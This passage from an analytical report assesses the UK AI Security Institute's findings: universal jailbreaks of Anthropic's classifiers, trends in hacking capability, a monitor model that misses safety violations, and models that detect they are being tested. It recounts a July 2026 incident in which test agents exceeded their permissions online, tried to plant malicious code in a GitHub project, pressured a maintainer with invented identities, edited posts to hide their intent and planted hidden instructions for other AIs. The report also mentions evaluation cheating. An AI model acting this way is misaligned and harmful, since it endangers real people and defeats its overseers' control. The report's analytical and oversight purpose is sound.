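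Anthropic made changes too. AISI and CAISI both attacked successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guarded its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic changed the system's design and improved particular filters. CAISI shares the credit for these changes, and it alone found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

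These accounts come from the companies and AISI, which all have an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. They are still fairly convincing because they link specific findings to specific fixes, but they do not show how much safer the products became. Such fixes might help explain why the newer of the two unnamed systems in AISI's trends report was so much harder to jailbreak.

Whittaker mentions no launch that either company delayed or cancelled because of AISI's findings. A short delay would be hard to spot from outside, since developers rarely announce release dates far in advance. A company also has little reason to hold back a model if it can repair the filter around it in a few days. The 2025 tests did not show what a company would do about a danger that no filter could contain.

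AISI has had some influence on company policy as well as on products. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models, and AISI followed up with a conference where developers could compare their safety policies. British and South Korean diplomacy probably did more than any test result to secure the commitments.

### British ministers

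AISI's most prominent advice to ministers was its directors' four-page letter to Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

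They also gave a reason for acting before the evidence was complete. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This argument is serious but difficult to test. If the warning signs come too late to be useful, a government has to act on a judgement it cannot yet check, and a mistaken warning would look the same as a correct one for some time.

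The letter did contain some evidence. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that it cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It also cited AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it was also shown written reasoning. In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. These results matter for oversight because developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the letter also covered how quickly AI is improving at hacking.

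The next day, Burnham read out the letter's main conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and called for international agreement on four principles: that humans keep control of AI, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check how developers manage them, and that AI is used for good and kept out of the wrong hands. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

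This is direct, documented use of AISI's work at the top of government, but the letter probably did more to justify the announcements than to prompt them. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and a cyberattack, which he believed was AI-assisted, had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. A new cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 are also unlikely to have been prepared in one night. AISI's earlier private briefings may well have shaped them, though outsiders cannot trace that.

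Burnham also decided to publish it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office, says that he asked AISI to release it that afternoon. The press release repeated the warning about a tipping point but left out AISI's statement that it was highly uncertain, which made the warning sound more confident than AISI's own. Burnham had been more careful in front of MPs, where he added that it was not "all doom".

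The announcements did give AISI more work. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, and AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. He also offered companies independent evaluation of their models and asked them to be transparent. That was still a request, although one of his four principles was that independent experts should be able to check the companies' work.

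## Which warnings and trend estimates held up

AISI's first published results, from May 2024, covered five publicly available models, identified only by colours. On more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and take up to an hour per question. The best models solved over half of 83 hacking puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students. As agents, two models completed 20–40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. None completed a long task, which could take a person over four hours. Safeguards were poor, and with simple attacks AISI got every model it attacked to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five tries.

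These results were a sound description of early 2024, though the evidence was thin in places. AISI used only twelve university-level puzzles and had an AI model mark the science answers. On partly correct answers, that model agreed with human markers much less often than they agreed with each other. The findings about what models could do have held up better than those about what they couldn't. Within about two years, models could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert around 20 hours.

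### The trends report of December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it "should not be read as a forecast", so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to predict 2026. But people mostly use trend lines to learn what is coming, so it is reasonable to ask whether the trends and warnings matched what happened next.

| What AISI reported in December 2025 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
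| The length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles in eight months at most | 4.7 months by February 2026, and newer models beat that pace | Right as a limit, too slow as an estimate |
| Models struggle with multi-step attacks on a network | Models completed such attacks in simulations from April 2026 | Right at the time, out of date in four months |
| AISI could bypass every system's safeguards, but the best took far more effort | A new automated attack beat the best-defended systems in February 2026 | Held up |
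| Open models trail closed ones by four to eight months | Estimates in 2026 ran from about two months to eight | Mostly held up |
| No model had tried to copy itself or underperform without prompting | Agents in a July 2026 test attacked real people, which was neither | Not contradicted, but the danger took another form |

### How fast hacking ability is growing

To measure a model's time horizon, AISI first needs to know how long each hacking task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length that matches a chosen success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. To get the doubling time,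 AISI fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models at each date.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A one-hour horizon would therefore become about 2.8 hours after a year with a doubling time of eight months, and about 5.9 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

AISI gave eight months as "an estimated upper bound", meaning progress might well be faster. It left that qualification out of the report's executive summary, where most readers would have seen the figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, disclosed that the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since done much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump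 or the start of a faster trend.

The revision probably has more to do with the starting date. The December chart went back to early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month trend begins in late 2024, with the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out the slower early period makes progress look faster. That is a reasonable choice if reasoning models did change the pace, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The success rate also differed, at 50% in the December chart and 80% in the May figures, but this does not explain the revision, because in November 2025 AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both rates.

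The test can also show that the newest models' time horizons are long, but not how long, because these models reliably complete its longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. The estimate of the earlier trend is more robust, since leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. However, outsiders cannot rerun the calculation because AISI keeps its tasks private.

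The limit on text strongly affected AISI's estimates. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, a token being a short piece of text such as part of a word. The limit makes models comparable over time but cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most work. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reported that the horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 when the limit was raised to 50 million tokens. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold rise equals about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than the longest task in the set AISI described in May.

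For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, although AISI did not fit the two trends to the same period. No single doubling time is correct, since a well-funded attacker would care about the higher limit, while someone comparing models from different years has good reason to prefer the lower one.

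METR's tests of software engineering offer a partial check on AISI's estimate that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. AISI calculated from METR's data that horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The estimates are close even though METR's tasks are different and broader. But AISI adopted its method from METR and many of the models are presumably the same, so any flaw in the method would affect both estimates. Their agreement therefore supports the conclusion that progress was fast more strongly than it supports either exact figure.

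None of these figures measures how well a model would attack a real organisation, because the tasks are self-contained puzzles. AISI also has more realistic simulated networks, called cyber ranges, but at first these had no active defenders and the attacker started with access to the network. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled in these networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, reported steady gains as models received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

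AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, weakens the objection that the networks were too easy. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also described a large jump. AISI consulted the centre when building its harder ranges, so this opinion is not entirely independent.

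AISI's published numbers on hacking understated the risk from AI. A company that had planned its defences around a doubling time of eight months would have been underprepared by the spring.

### Safeguards, biology, open models and persuasion

AISI reported in December that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. More encouragingly, the effort required rose fortyfold between two unnamed systems, from ten minutes with a publicly known trick to over seven hours with a new method. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into defence.

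Both parts of that assessment have held up. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This confirms that even strong safeguards can fail. The hours of expert effort needed to break a safeguard are also a less reassuring measure now, because an attacker with an automated tool needs fewer hours.

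In biology, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, higher odds don't mean that the success rate rose by the same factor. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 20%. If 20% had succeeded, it would be about 54%.

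The evidence that AI helps novices plan dangerous work is stronger than the evidence that it helps them complete it. Carrying out a feasible protocol still takes laboratory skills that are hard to write down. AISI confirmed in a real laboratory that some AI-written protocols were feasible, and said that in its internal studies novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may have been more motivated or more able. AISI gave no success rates for these studies in the report.

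AISI took its estimate of the gap between open and closed models from outside data. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind on an index of general ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. That range has held up fairly well, though later estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, vary a lot depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb, put it only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on The Last Ones the model did worse than one released seven months earlier.

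GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in AISI's July comparison, was four to seven months behind on hacking. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. AISI also disclosed that it had measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed, as the December report had said of open models in general. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the later jump as quickly. Defenders may therefore have longer to prepare than the four-month figure suggests, but they should not count on it. Safeguards would give defenders little extra time, because those on the open models barely hindered AISI's testing.

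On persuasion, AISI relied on its study in *Science*, which measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked with AI models. Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than its size, so a small open model could rival a large commercial one. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study was large enough to be strong evidence that talking with an AI model can shift opinions in an experiment, but it is weaker evidence about elections, where people choose whom to talk to and hear from many sides.

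AISI did not overstate AI's effect on belief in misinformation. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that about 13% of those eligible to vote had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, talking to an AI model and searching the internet had almost the same effect on political knowledge, and both increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones. AISI concluded that greater persuasive ability had not yet led more people to believe misinformation, but acknowledged that other studies disagreed.

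### The tests that reached real people

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models on them in 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

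In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent people harmful files and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. OpenAI described a server on the public internet that held attack code, but the setup did not work. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

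The episode is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, as some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules, and AISI's account reflects badly on the institute itself. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, but had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

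The agents may have thought that everything around them was part of the exercise. AISI could not rule this out in August, but its later work weakened that explanation. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often judged such an attack harmful. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security for this incident and three of its own, but also its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

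The incident supports AISI's general warning that agents were becoming more autonomous and harder to control, but the December report had focused on two other behaviours. These were self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms on a test. On 11 simplified self-replication tasks, the best models' success rate had risen from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. AISI had found no model attempting either behaviour spontaneously, and it found no signs of sandbagging in more than 2,700 test transcripts. The July agents pursued the goal AISI had set, using the internet access they had in ways AISI had not foreseen. They did not replicate themselves, sandbag or break out of AISI's secure test environment.

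AISI had some warning from its own research. In April 2026 it reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It still ran these tests with open internet access and no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring caught the problem on the fourth day, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI said it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. This was a serious lapse because AISI's main job is to notice when models become more dangerous.

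AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and AISI has tightened its controls on what the agents can reach. New monitoring can block an agent's actions as they happen. AISI also promised extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. In late September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same kind, this time in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models.
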